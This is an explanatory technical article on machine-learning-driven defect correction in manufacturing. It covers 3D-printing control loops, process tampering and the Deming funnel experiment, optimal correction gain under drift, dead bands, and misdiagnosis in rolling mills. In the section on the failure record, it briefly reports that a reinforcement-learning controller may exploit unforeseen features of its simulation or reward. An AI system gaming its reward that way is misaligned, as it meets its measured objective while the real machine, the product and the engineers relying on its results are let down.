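# Automatic defect correction in manufacturing controlled by machine learning: how a correction can cause the failure it was meant to prevent, and how to guard against it

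## How a production line corrects its own defects

In automatic defect correction, a control system changes a machine's process settings, such as temperature, speed, pressure or flow, when measurements show the product moving away from its specification. Factories had automatic controllers long before machine learning, and many of them respond to one or two numbers from a gauge. With machine learning, a controller can use a camera image or a hundred sensor signals to make changes that used to wait for an experienced operator.

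3D printing shows why a manufacturer would want to correct defects during production rather than after inspection. *Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing* (Yang, Rao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each layer has a 1.14% chance of containing a defect and layers fail independently. A part of 100 layers then has a 68% chance of containing at least one defect. By the final inspection, later layers have sealed the defect in. A harmful correction, meaning an automatic change that leaves the product, machine or people worse off than no change would have, becomes just as permanent once the next layer covers it.

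Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), part of the US Department of Energy, presented a controller for 3D printing large composite parts in 2026. ORNL's *Error correction tech boosts the 3D printing of big composite parts* describes a boxcar-sized printer with a robotic nozzle that lays down heated plastic composite to form parts such as wall sections, boat-hull moulds and car bumpers. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Manufacturing*, show that layers can separate if they cool too much and collapse if they stay too hot. ORNL's controller adjusts print speed to avoid both failures. Faster printing brings the nozzle back to the same spot sooner, so the layer below has less time to cool.

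*Real-time defect correction in large-scale polymer additive manufacturing via thermal imaging* describes an earlier Oak Ridge system that combined a thermal camera with a laser that measures surface shape, and adjusted the flow of material. According to CompositesWorld's *Thermwood advances LSAM capabilities with automatic print temperature monitoring*, the machine maker Thermwood has a commercial version of the temperature-to-speed loop, in which a sensor reads the layer less than half an inch ahead of the nozzle and the printer regulates its own feed speed.

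### The correction loop, step by step

All these systems run a correction loop. They measure the product or process, diagnose a deviation, choose a setting change, apply it, and measure again.

The ORNL printer takes measurements with a ring of six thermal cameras around the nozzle and with sensors for the nozzle's position, its speed and the temperature of the plastic leaving it. Computer vision finds the hot material in each thermal image and reads its temperature. Machine learning most often enters a correction loop at this step, because a controller cannot use an image until it has been converted into a quantity. *Integrating Machine Learning with Multimodal Monitoring System Utilizing Acoustic and Vision Sensing* (2025), a paper on laser-based metal printing, reports that current approaches often determine only whether a defect is present. That is enough to stop a machine, but to make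 a correction, the controller also needs to know which way the process has gone wrong and how far.

Diagnosis means working out how much of a deviation is random variation and how much is drift. Random variation is the scatter between parts that a stable process produces, and adjustment cannot remove it. Drift is a lasting change, such as tool wear, that adjustment can offset. A learned model may also name a cause. The research printer CAXTON, for example, uses images of the nozzle to judge which setting is off. Diagnosis was easy in ORNL's demonstration because the researchers created the fault themselves, using the one setting that the controller was there to change. They printed a hexagon bigger than a truck tyre and began at a low speed, so that the material was about 30% too cool when the next layer arrived.

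Choosing the change means fixing its direction and size. A simple cooling model shows what is involved (the numbers are illustrative and not ORNL's). Plastic that leaves the nozzle at temperature $T_0$ into air at $T_a$ has, after $t$ seconds, the temperature

$$T = T_a + (T_0 - T_a)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the material and the thickness of the bead. Take $T_0$ = 200 °C, $T_a$ = 25 °C, $\tau$ = 200 seconds and a nozzle path of 7.2 metres per layer. At 40 millimetres per second the nozzle needs 180 seconds for a lap, and the layer below has cooled to 96 °C when it returns. If the target is 121 °C, the lap should take 120 seconds, which means a speed of 60 millimetres per second. Engineers call the fraction of the measured error that one correction tries to remove the gain. A gain of 1 goes straight to 60. A gain of one half aims to recover half of the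 missing 25 degrees and sets about 49. A controller that jumped to 90 would bring the layer to 142 °C, well on the hot side of the target.

Machine learning can also help with this step. ORNL's team used it to build a digital twin, a virtual replica of the printing process on which engineers can try new shapes and materials without spoiling a part. In other systems, a model chooses the setting. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from Liveline Technologies, for polymer processes in car-parts plants. One model uses 120 time steps of signals such as barrel temperature and screw speed to predict the next 30 steps of outputs such as part dimensions. A second model learns a control policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It trains with the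 first model as a simulator. Every deviation from target reduces its reward, with an extra penalty for leaving the specification limits.

Ordinary control software usually carries out the change, but this step can still delay a learned system. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models often produce abstract results, which an engineer must interpret before anyone can decide what to do to the machine.

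The check that closes the loop takes time. Delay is the time, or the number of parts, between a change of setting and the measurement that shows its effect. In the printing example, the full effect of a new speed appears only after a complete lap, because until then the nozzle is passing over plastic that cooled partly while the printer was running at the old speed. ORNL reports that its controller can detect and correct differences of a few degrees in this way.

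### Correcting this part, the next part or the next step

The Oak Ridge controller uses feedback within a part, which means it measures an object and changes the settings while that object is still being built. One machine can run several such loops at different speeds. *Accelerating Large-Format Metal Additive Manufacturing* describes Oak Ridge work on titanium printing for aerospace in which the system measures the height of the layer between layers and the size of the pool of molten metal in real time. It adjusts laser power, print speed and deposition rate.

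When a factory can't measure a product until it is finished, it can use run-to-run control, which adjusts settings between batches or parts based on measurements of earlier ones. A chip plant might measure the thickness of a film on one batch of wafers and change the deposition time for the next. The method cannot correct a defect in the part already measured, and it assumes that the next part will resemble the last. Yang and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails in 3D printing, since a factory may print a design only once.

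Feedforward control adjusts for a deviation measured upstream. If a sheet arrives at a press slightly too thick, the controller changes the pressing force before the press closes. This is attractive in car-body assembly because, as Yang and colleagues note, variation in one step can introduce a stream of variation in the steps that follow. Feedforward can prevent a defect that feedback could respond to only after it occurred. But it works only if the controller correctly predicts how the deviation will affect the product, and it doesn't check the result, so engineers commonly pair it with feedback.

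### Who authorises the change

Factories can give the same model different levels of control. An advisory system displays a diagnosis or a proposed setting, and the operator decides on and makes any change. A system that acts after approval prepares the exact command and sends it once a person confirms. A system that acts alone changes the setting without waiting for approval, and people find out afterward from a screen or a log.

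Requiring operator approval adds human judgement but also delay. In the printing example, if an operator takes four minutes to confirm a speed change, the plastic it was meant to correct is already two layers down. Designers of fast processes therefore have reason to let the system act alone and to add other safeguards. The Liveline system always runs a fallback controller in parallel. This is a simpler, well-understood controller that takes over when the model is unavailable or not trusted. It takes control if the learned policy proposes a setting outside the permitted range, or if an operator uses the override, which is the power to refuse, reverse or stop an automatic correction.

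### How common autonomous correction is

Surveys record which technologies companies use but not whether the systems may act without human approval, so they give only a rough idea of how many do. OECD's *AI in manufacturing* gives the broadest figures, taken from official 2024 statistics on European Union manufacturers with ten or more employees. Of these manufacturers, 10.6% used AI. Only 2.8% used it to optimise production processes, including predictive maintenance and quality control, and 1.5% used AI to move robots, vehicles, drones or other machines through autonomous decisions. Use has grown since. Salikhov's *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in EU Industry* puts the share of enterprises using at least one AI technology at 17.27% in 2025, up from 6.93% in 2021.

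Industry surveys give much higher numbers, probably because companies interested in the subject are more likely to answer. In the 2026 *Survey* by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, a US industry body, 76% of respondents use vision systems and 66% use machine learning, but only 10% place their factories in the top three of ten levels of digital maturity. They expect adaptive process control to be among the technologies that spread most by 2028. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026*, based on the consultancy's survey of more than 140 manufacturers, comes closest to measuring automatic correction. In that survey, 42% reported machine learning or deep learning and 18% reported "physical AI" or closed-loop systems. Companies had rolled out only about one in five of their AI applications consistently across sites.

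The 18% includes robots as well as process control, and the sample leans towards adopters, so probably well under 18% of all manufacturers let a learned model change process settings without approval. This is consistent with *Advanced manufacturing and process innovation* (Buntz, 2025), which finds production lines that sense, decide and act "only at the leading edge". An engineer interviewed by Manufacturing Dive similarly calls current practice "semiautomatic", with people still validating whatever the plan did not foresee. Models seem most often to advise people and least often to act on their own, but these sources are not enough to put a reliable percentage on either.

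### Four ways a correction causes the failure

An automatic system may make a correction that isn't needed. *Defect Mitigation for Robot Arm-Based Additive Manufacturing Utilizing Intelligent Control and IoT* (Ali, Gassen and Liu, 2025) describes a robot arm that finds holes in a printed layer and fills them with plastic. The system cannot yet distinguish a designed hole from a defect, so it would also fill a hole meant for a bolt.

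It may treat the wrong cause, or move the setting the wrong way. Suppose that the plastic in a large printer is cold because the nozzle heater is failing: a controller that responds by printing faster pushes more plastic past the weak heater each second, and the plastic comes out colder still. (Thickness control in rolling mills has a well-known version of this error, in which the controller misreads an out-of-round roll.)

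Even when the diagnosis is correct, the correction can come too late or be too large. If a controller keeps raising the speed because the cameras still show plastic laid before the first change, the layers end up too hot to support the ones above them.

The last kind is the hardest to notice because the measured quantity improves while another gets worse. Ali and colleagues' robot can close a hole but leave too much plastic on the surface, a side effect they list as still to be fixed.

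The results from Ali and colleagues also show that a success rate can easily miss such harm. The robot's camera detected all 49 of the two-millimetre holes in the test sample, for a reported detection rate of 100%. But the sample contained no intentional holes, and the camera cannot detect voids below the surface. A test of a correcting system has to include cases in which the right action is to do nothing, and it has to measure more than the quantity the system corrects.

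### What the record of failures contains

There is little public documentation of factory failures that investigators traced to a machine-learned correction. The factory cases in public databases tend to be of another kind. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 242*, for example, a worker in India died when a robot in a car-parts factory fell on him after a sensor snag. The accident had nothing to do with adjusting a process.

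The scarcity of reported failures is weak evidence of safety. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor starts from events in a news database, and a scrapped batch of bumpers rarely makes the news. The factory may not recognise the failure either, because a part that the controller spoiled looks like any other reject unless someone compares it with the log of setting changes. Few companies seem ready to investigate in this way. Grant Thornton's 2026 survey, *Manufacturing insights*, found that 7% of manufacturers have a tested plan for responding to an AI incident.

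Engineers therefore know about harmful corrections mostly from experiments, simulation and older automatic control. The experiments use real machines but are small. ORNL's account covers one demonstration print and gives no strength tests and no comparison with an uncontrolled part. Most research on reinforcement learning relies on simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which reviews comparable applications, found very few studies of real deployment. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) points out that a learning system may also exploit unforeseen features of the simulation or the reward, and so do well in ways that would not work on the real machine.

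The Liveline system is the fullest case here of evidence from working factories. Its makers manage more than 200 pairs of models on ten production lines, have run the system since 2023, and report no safety incidents attributable to it. They also report a gain of 28 to 45% in process capability, an index of how comfortably the output fits within its specification limits. Gu and colleagues state that the figures come from the company's internal dashboards, not an outside audit. The gain is measured against a simulated baseline, produced by running the learned process model forward with the recorded settings. The absence of safety incidents also doesn't show how many corrections made a part worse without causing a safety incident.

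Manufacturers have used older forms of automatic control the longest, and much of what they learned also applies to machine learning. A heater or a roll responds to a new setting in the same way whether a formula or a neural network chose it, so the established results on needless adjustment, delay and excessive gain apply to both. Those results are less useful when a model gives a wrong result with high confidence for an unfamiliar image.

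## Deciding whether to adjust the process at all

A correction loop that responds to random variation can make products worse, even when its sensor is accurate and its changes take effect as intended. The next part will have a different random error whatever the controller does, so the correction does not cancel that error and leaves the machine off target.

Statisticians use the word "tampering" for adjusting a stable process in response to random variation. Shraim, in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, attributes the idea behind it to Walter Shewhart, who founded statistical process control in the 1920s and described two mistakes: reacting to random variation as if the process had changed, and dismissing a real change as random variation. A controller that adjusts after every part makes the first mistake whenever the process is stable, and one that never adjusts makes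 the second whenever the process drifts.

### The funnel experiment

The statistician W. Edwards Deming devised the funnel experiment to demonstrate tampering. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target, and tries to get the marble to stop as close to the target as possible. The marble rolls a short, unpredictable distance each time. Deming compared four rules for placing the funnel:

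1. Keep it above the target throughout.
2. After each drop, move it from its current position by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction.
3. After each drop, place it as far from the target as the marble landed, but on the opposite side.
4. After each drop, place it over the spot where the marble stopped.

The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces a table in which Deming applied all four rules to the same 15 random errors. The worst miss is 5 units under rule 1, 10 under rule 2 and 16 under rule 3. The average squared miss rises from 7.6 under rule 1 to 20.7 under rule 2 and 84.7 under rule 3. Under rule 4, the worst miss is only 7 units, but every marble from the fourth drop onward lands on the same side of the target.

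Fifteen drops is a short run. In the long run, according to Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment*, rule 2 gives twice the variance of rule 1, while rules 3 and 4 are unstable. Under rule 3, the drops swing from side to side in ever wider swings, and under rule 4, they drift away from the target.

All three bad rules have equivalents in control software. Rule 2 is a controller with a gain of 1. A programmer implements rule 3 by calculating each new setting from the original recipe and the latest error, forgetting that an earlier correction was already in force. Rule 4 can occur when a model keeps updating its reference for a good part from the most recent parts.

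Shraim repeated the comparison with engineering students and a catapult. Their shots varied most when they adjusted the catapult as they saw fit to hit a target 80 inches away. The variation fell substantially when they stopped the catapult from moving during launch and agreed on one way to hold and release it. Random variation has causes too, but people have to remove them by changing the equipment or the method.

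### Why correcting a stable process adds variance

The cost of tampering follows from a short calculation. Let $m_t$ be the offset, meaning how far from target the machine is set when it makes part $t$. The part's error $y_t$ is that offset plus random variation $e_t$, which has variance $s^2$ and is independent from one part to the next. The controller can measure only the sum. With gain $g$ it removes a fraction of the measured error before the next part:

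$$y_t = m_t + e_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t - g\,y_t = (1-g)\,m_t - g\,e_t$$

Each correction therefore removes some of the old offset and adds a new one, $-g\,e_t$, copied from the last part's random error. When the loop has settled, the variance $M$ of the offset stays the same from part to part, so

$$M = (1-g)^2 M + g^2 s^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad M = \frac{g\,s^2}{2-g}$$

The variance of the product is the random variation plus the variance of the offset:

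$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = s^2 + \frac{g\,s^2}{2-g} = \frac{2s^2}{2-g}$$

Full correction, with $g = 1$, doubles the variance. A gain of 0.2 adds about 11%, and only a gain of zero adds nothing. The loop is unstable at gains of 2 or more.

The effect on scrap can be larger than one would expect from these figures. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the specification allows three standard deviations on either side of the target. Without adjustment, the process produces about 27 defective parts in 10,000. A gain of 0.2 raises that to about 44, and full correction raises it to about 340.

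Hardt and Siu derive an equivalent formula in *Cycle to Cycle Manufacturing Process Control* and test it by bending sheet metal, measuring the angle of each part and adjusting the punch depth for the next. At a gain of 1.8, the variance was 10.2 times that of the uncorrected process, compared with a predicted 10.0. At a gain of 0.2, it was 1.015 times, compared with a predicted 1.11. The uncorrected baselines came from a few dozen parts at most, too few to determine whether the increase at low gain was 1.5% or 11%. The experiment confirms that aggressive correction of a stable process greatly increases its variance.

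### MacGregor's reply

Leaving a process alone is a mistake if it drifts, as many machines do, unlike the funnel in the funnel experiment, which never moves by itself. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted that active control can increase variance but argued that such situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, such as chemicals, where automatic control had worked very well for decades.

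Drift enters the calculation as one more term. Suppose that between one part and the next the offset also takes a random step with variance $w^2$, independent of everything else. This is a random walk. The steps accumulate, so the process has no tendency to return to target. The offset now follows

$$m_{t+1} = (1-g)\,m_t - g\,e_t + (\text{drift step})$$

and its settled variance satisfies $M = (1-g)^2M + g^2s^2 + w^2$. Solving for $M$ and adding the random variation gives

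$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = s^2 + \frac{g^2 s^2 + w^2}{g\,(2-g)}$$

The two terms in the numerator represent the two mistakes. The first is the random variation that the controller copies into the setting, which grows with the gain. The second is the drift, which becomes very large when divided by a very small $g$.

Suppose $s = 1$ and $w = 0.3$. Each step of drift is then less than a third the size of the ordinary scatter, too small for anyone to see by comparing two parts.

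| Gain | Variance, stable process | Variance, drifting process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.53 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| 0.26 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.09 |

Without correction, a process that starts on target has a variance of $1 + 0.09n$ after $n$ steps of drift. The variance is still low for the first few parts, but it is higher than under full correction after 13 steps and reaches 10 after 100.

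Setting the derivative of the variance formula to zero gives the best gain as the positive solution of

$$s^2 g^2 + w^2 g - w^2 = 0$$

which is 0.258 in this example. Only the ratio of drift to random variation matters. If $w$ is a tenth of $s$, the best gain is about 0.10, and if the two are equal it is about 0.62. The minimum is fairly flat, so an engineer who chooses 0.2 instead of 0.26 loses less than 1%. (The calculation assumes that the controller can measure each part before making the next. Delay lowers the gain that is safe to use.)

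Tool wear also makes a process drift, usually in one direction. If it moves the process by $c$ per part, this kind of loop settles at a lasting error of $c/g$. When Hardt and Siu imposed a steady shift of 1.51 degrees per part on their bending process and ran the loop at a gain of 0.5, the error settled at 3 degrees, as the formula predicts. They also switched to thinner steel, which would have moved the angle by 7.65 degrees at a fixed punch depth, and the same gain brought it back to target in five parts. So even a process with purely random scatter can need correction after a change of material.

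Their second experiment supports MacGregor more directly. In injection moulding, heat carries over from one cycle to the next, so errors tend to persist. Hardt and Siu used the diameter of each part to adjust how long the machine held pressure on the plastic for the next one. A gain of 0.2 cut the variance to about 40% of its uncorrected value, although almost the same controller had made bent metal less consistent.

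*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) gives evidence from full-scale production at a General Electric polymer plant, which adjusted the amount of catalyst in each batch to keep the polymer's viscosity at a target of 100 units. Based on plant records, a fixed amount of catalyst would have given a typical error (root mean square) of 6.00 units. Skilled operators had achieved 4.15. Several months after the plant installed a feedback formula, the typical error was 3.48, although the underlying process had become more variable and would have produced an error of 8.62 with no adjustment. The no-adjustment figures depend on an estimate of how strongly the catalyst affects viscosity, but the gap is too wide for an error in that estimate to explain all of it.

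In Vander Wiel and colleagues' model of the plant, past disturbances fade gradually, so the uncorrected error would level off. In a pure random walk, the error would grow without limit, but a physical machine usually reaches some limit first. Neither Deming nor MacGregor is right about all factories. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, conclude that the best scheme depends on the nature of the disturbance, how the process responds and the costs.

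### Telling drift from random variation

The traditional tool is the control chart, a plot of measurements in time order with a limit on either side of the average. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes its use in two steps. Engineers first calculate the limits from the scatter in historical data from the stable process, commonly setting them three standard deviations from the average. They then compare new measurements with those limits. A point outside suggests that something has changed, although with limits at three standard deviations, about one point in 370 will fall outside even when the process is stable and its measurements follow a bell-shaped distribution.

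A chart that plots each point separately is slow to reveal small drifts. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects them sooner because it adds up successive deviations beyond a small allowance, so when many slight errors fall in the same direction, their sum eventually crosses a limit.

The scatter of the process determines its control limits, while the designer or customer chooses the specification limits. If the specification allows only two standard deviations either side of target, about 4.6% of parts from a stable and perfectly centred process will fail. A controller that changes a setting after each reject is then tampering, even though the defects are real. This is a particular risk with machine learning, because factories often train vision models on parts that inspectors have labelled "pass" or "fail". Such a model can correctly recognise a defective part without providing any evidence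 that the process has moved.

Autocorrelation, the correlation between errors a given number of parts apart, is a more direct test of whether correction could help. If past errors do not predict the next one, feedback cannot help. An engineer can record 100 parts with the settings fixed and correlate each error with the one before. For a stable process, the result should usually fall between about −0.2 and 0.2. In Hardt and Siu's data, moulding errors were strongly correlated over one to five cycles, and bending errors showed no real correlation. Hardt (2008), in *Cycle To Cycle Control*, also suggests turning on the feedback to see whether the variance falls.

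The same record can provide estimates of $s$ and $w$, the only two quantities needed to calculate the best gain. Under the random-walk model, the difference between two parts made $k$ steps apart has variance $2s^2 + kw^2$. In the worked example, that is 2.09 for neighbouring parts and 3.8 for parts 20 steps apart, while for a stable process it stays at 2. When these variances are plotted against $k$, a straight line through them has a slope of $w^2$ and meets the vertical axis at $2s^2$.

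When a loop is running, its corrections change the correlation between neighbouring errors. In the model above, correcting a stable process creates a correlation of $-g/2$, so full correction ($g = 1$) produces −0.5. If the process drifts and the gain is at its best value, neighbouring errors are uncorrelated. A persistent negative correlation therefore suggests that the controller is overcorrecting, and a persistent positive one suggests that it is correcting too little.

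A control chart on the corrected process is also worthwhile, because correction can hide a fault that needs repair. At the General Electric plant, a lasting shift of 10.9 units in the underlying process would have appeared as a shift of only 2.8 in the corrected viscosity. Vander Wiel and colleagues set a CUSUM chart to detect shifts of that smaller size. Its signals led staff to a faulty catalyst valve and a weakness in the plant's heat exchange, neither of which feedback could have fixed.

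### Leaving small errors alone

Engineers can correct only some parts by using a dead band, a range within which the controller changes nothing. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, trace the idea to a 1963 analysis of machine tools by the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. The policy assumes that stopping a machine tool to adjust it costs about the same however small the change, and that the cost of being off target grows with the square of the error. If the process also drifts like the one above, the cheapest policy is to forecast the next error, do nothing while the forecast stays between two limits, and correct the whole forecast error when it crosses one.

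The forecast $f$ is a running average that gives most weight to recent parts:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \lambda\,(y_t - f_t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the best gain from the previous calculation, and $f$ returns to zero after each adjustment. In the worked example, a band of ±1 triggers an adjustment about once every 16 parts and gives a variance of about 1.55, compared with 1.35 for adjusting after every part. A band of ±2 triggers one about every 53 parts, but the variance rises to about 2.1, which is no better than full correction after every part.

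Applying the band to the forecast avoids many needless adjustments. If the process is stable, the forecast has a standard deviation of only 0.39, so it rarely leaves a band of ±1. A controller that applied the same band to single measurements would tamper with about 32% of the parts.

Del Castillo and Göb cite work showing that a policy similar to a dead band is best even when adjustments are free, if the adjustments themselves contain errors. This matters for a learned controller because its estimate of the necessary change is never exact. Trying to remove an offset smaller than the adjustment's typical error will, on average, leave the process further from its target. Del Castillo and Göb also describe a result for short production runs, in which the best band widens toward the end because fewer parts remain to benefit from a change.

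The band and the controller need to suit each other. In *A Study of R2R Control Improvement Using Adjustment Limit to Reduce Frequency*, Wang (2013) simulated run-to-run control with limits on the measured output. When successive disturbances were weakly correlated, limits of ±1 left the mean squared error of a standard controller at 0.49. For a self-tuning controller, which keeps re-estimating its model of the process, the same limits raised the error from 0.79 to 1.82.

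With several linked measurements, the band becomes a region, and *Multivariate bounded process adjustment schemes* describes finding its best shape as difficult. Del Castillo and Göb suspect that a circle is best for two measurements on a common scale, but they use a tilted square to keep the calculation manageable. A controller with a hundred sensor signals has far more than two measurements to handle, so its designers will probably have to choose the region by simulation.

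### When a learned anomaly detector replaces the control chart

A control chart tracks a known quantity, such as thickness, so each signal has a direction and a size. A learned anomaly detector usually gives a single score for how much an image or a set of sensor readings differs from its training examples. A high score is evidence that a part is unusual, but it does not show that a setting has moved. A scratch, dust on the lens or a new shade of raw material can raise the score while the process is unchanged.

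If the controller mistakes an isolated flaw for drift, it spoils the parts that follow. Suppose the process is on target, but one flawed part measures five standard deviations too thick. At a gain of 0.26, the controller sets the next part 1.3 standard deviations too thin. The two after that are too thin by 0.96 and 0.71 standard deviations on average, as the controller gradually undoes its correction.

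The opposite failure is to miss a shift because it does not look unusual. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) distinguishes anomaly detection, which looks for rare observations, from process monitoring, which often has to find deviations that are common in general but unacceptable relative to a specific reference. For example, a wall two millimetres thick may be common across a factory's products but wrong for today's order. Similarly, a detector trained on parts from both new and worn tools may accept wear as normal.

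Researchers are trying to combine learned scores with control charts. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* adds a method that ranks a new score against scores from earlier acceptable parts, so engineers can set a limit for a chosen false-alarm rate without assuming the scores follow a bell curve. *VSCOUT* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, to find outliers in historical records. This can help engineers avoid basing their limits on a period when the process was already disturbed.

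Better limits make an alarm more trustworthy, but it still does not measure drift. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) notes that even in the traditional method, an alarm is meant to prompt investigation as well as correction. A safer design uses the anomaly score and the drift forecast for separate decisions. When the score is high, the system can hold the part for inspection and leave its measurement out of the forecast. The controller changes settings only when the forecast of a physical quantity leaves the dead band. If the score stays high for many parts in a row, something has probably changed, but it could be the camera, the material or any of several settings.

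## Finding the cause before correcting it

A controller can detect a real change and still make the product worse, because two causes can produce the same reading and need opposite corrections. Neither a drift forecast nor an anomaly score identifies the cause. The best-known example is in rolling mills, which squeeze metal strip between rolls to make it thinner.

### A controller that closes the gap when it should open it

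The rolling force stretches the frame of the mill and pushes the rolls apart. A controller can therefore estimate the exit thickness by adding this stretch to the gap that the rolls would have with no metal between them. Engineers call this method a gaugemeter. If $G$ is the empty gap, $F$ the rolling force and $M$ the stiffness of the mill (the force that stretches it by one unit), the estimate is

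$$\hat h = G + \frac{F}{M}$$

When thicker metal arrives, the rolling force rises, which raises the thickness estimate, and the controller narrows the gap between the rolls. Prinz, Steinboeck and colleagues call this the most common and well-proven way to control thickness in industrial mills (*Automatic gauge control under laterally asymmetric rolling conditions combined with feedforward*, 2017).

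The estimate assumes that the rolls are round and turn about their centres. An off-centre roll closes the gap by some amount $r$ at one point in each turn, and the position sensor on the mill's hydraulic cylinder does not register it. The true thickness is then

$$h = G - r + \frac{F}{M}$$

The force depends on how much the rolls thin the metal. If $H$ is the incoming thickness, $h$ the outgoing thickness, and $K$ the stiffness of the metal, the force changes by $\Delta F = K(\Delta H - \Delta h)$.

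Suppose that $K$ equals $M$, the incoming metal is uniform and the roll closes the gap by 20 micrometres. Without control, $G$ stays where it is and

$$\Delta h = -r - \frac{K}{M}\,\Delta h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta h = \frac{-r}{1 + K/M} = -10 \text{ micrometres}$$

The strip comes out 10 micrometres too thin, but the extra force makes the gaugemeter show it as 10 too thick. The controller closes the gap by 10. That thins the strip by another 5 and raises the force again, so the gaugemeter still shows an excess of 5. Further corrections of 5, 2.5 and so on follow until the estimate is back on target, which happens when $\Delta G = -\Delta F/M$. Putting this into the equation for the true thickness gives

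$$\Delta h = -r + \Delta G + \frac{\Delta F}{M} = -r = -20 \text{ micrometres}$$

The controller has doubled the error, and its own reading is now perfect.

The same controller works well when the incoming metal is too thick, which is the problem it was built for. If the rolls are round and the metal is 20 micrometres too thick, the strip comes out 10 micrometres too thick without correction. The gaugemeter again shows an excess of 10 micrometres, the controller again closes the gap by 20 micrometres in total, and the error disappears. The force and gap readings are identical in both cases, so a learned model that receives only those two readings at one moment cannot tell the causes apart, however much data it is trained on.

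### Why a weaker correction is only a compromise

An engineer might try to limit the damage by correcting only a fraction $\alpha$ of the stretch. A patent, *Gage control system for rolling mill*, gives the resulting error for both causes. With $K = M$ and a disturbance of 20 micrometres in each case, its formulas give:

| Fraction of stretch corrected | Error from thicker metal (micrometres) | Error from off-centre roll (micrometres) |
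|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

The two errors in each row add up to 20, so when the controller reduces one, it increases the other by the same amount. If both disturbances are present, independent and equally large, the best fraction is zero. If the incoming thickness varies with a standard deviation of 20 micrometres and the roll contributes 10, the best fraction is 0.75. The exit thickness then has a standard deviation of 8.9, compared with 11.2 without control and 10 with full correction. This improvement is small, given that the controller could remove most of the variation if the cause of each error were known. Prinz and colleagues note that off-centre rolls limit the gain that mills can use in practice.

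### How mills separate the two causes

To tell two causes apart, a controller needs to measure something that they affect differently. In a rolling mill, it can use the timing of the variation, because the effect of an off-centre roll repeats with each turn and most variation in the incoming metal does not.

Another patent, *Methods and Apparatus for the Detection and Correction of Roll Eccentricity*, attributes as much as 10 to 30% of the thickness spread after one pass to off-centre and out-of-round rolls. One of the three methods it describes for isolating this effect is a "kiss pass" test, in which operators press the turning rolls together with no metal between them and record how the force varies. Incoming metal cannot cause this variation, so it must come mainly from the rolls. But the test stops production, and it misses changes in the rolls' shape as they heat up, which can be as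 large as the grinding errors it detects.

Mills can also fit sensors that measure the angle of each roll, so that the controller can identify the force changes that repeat with the rotation. These sensors are expensive and need regular maintenance in the harsh environment of a mill. The patent instead proposes an electronic filter that follows the roll's speed and passes only force changes near its turning frequency. At the speeds given in the patent, large supporting rolls about 1.3 metres in diameter turn two to five times a second. Two filters in series can lock on to the turning frequency within 20 to 30 seconds, whereas this could take 20 to 30 minutes with the unfiltered signal.

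Once the controller has isolated the roll's contribution, it can respond to it in the opposite way. The system in *Gage control system for rolling mill* makes the mill behave as if it were softer, but only at the turning frequency. When the force rises in step with the roll, the controller opens the gap. This corresponds to a negative $\alpha$ in the formula. A value of −9, for example, would reduce the error caused by a 20-micrometre eccentricity to 1.8 micrometres. But a ripple of the same frequency in the incoming metal would pass through almost unchanged.

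Separating the causes also creates a new way to fail. The same patent warns that some earlier systems could amplify the eccentricity if engineers set the gain or timing wrong. A correcting ripple of the right size gives no benefit if it is a sixth of a turn out of step, and does harm if further out. At three turns a second, a sixth of a turn takes about 56 milliseconds.

A gauge placed after the rolls measures thickness directly, but the strip takes time to reach it. If the gauge is two metres away, a roll 1.3 metres in diameter makes about half a turn before the strip arrives, so a correction based on that reading would come when the opposite correction is needed. The gauge's readings, averaged over many turns, are still a useful check on slow errors in the gaugemeter.

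For a learned controller, the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of model. A network that receives force readings over several turns, together with the roll angle, at least has the information it needs. Designers can look for missing inputs before training by listing the causes of each symptom, the correction each cause needs and the measurement that would distinguish them. If two causes need opposite corrections and no measurement distinguishes them (an image from the CAXTON printer can fit more than one wrong setting, for example), it is safer for the controller to leave the setting alone and ask for a diagnosis.

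### When the sensor is wrong

A faulty sensor is a cause too, and the right correction for it is to repair the sensor. Suppose that a gauge begins to read too high by a constant bias $b$. The controller can see only the sum of the machine's offset $m$ and the bias. With gain $g$, and leaving out random variation, the loop follows

$$m_{t+1} = m_t - g\,(m_t + b)$$

which settles at $m = -b$. The product ends up off target by the full size of the bias, whatever the gain. A lower gain only delays the harm: at a gain of 0.2, the offset reaches 89% of the bias after ten parts.

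Without a correction loop, the same gauge fault would cause a false alarm. The control chart would jump and an engineer would investigate, but the parts would still be good. A loop adjusts the process until the chart returns to target, which pushes the parts themselves off target. If the gauge's bias is twice the standard deviation of the process and the specification allows three standard deviations on either side of the target, about one part in six will be out of specification. A factory that inspects its parts with the same gauge will still pass nearly all of them.

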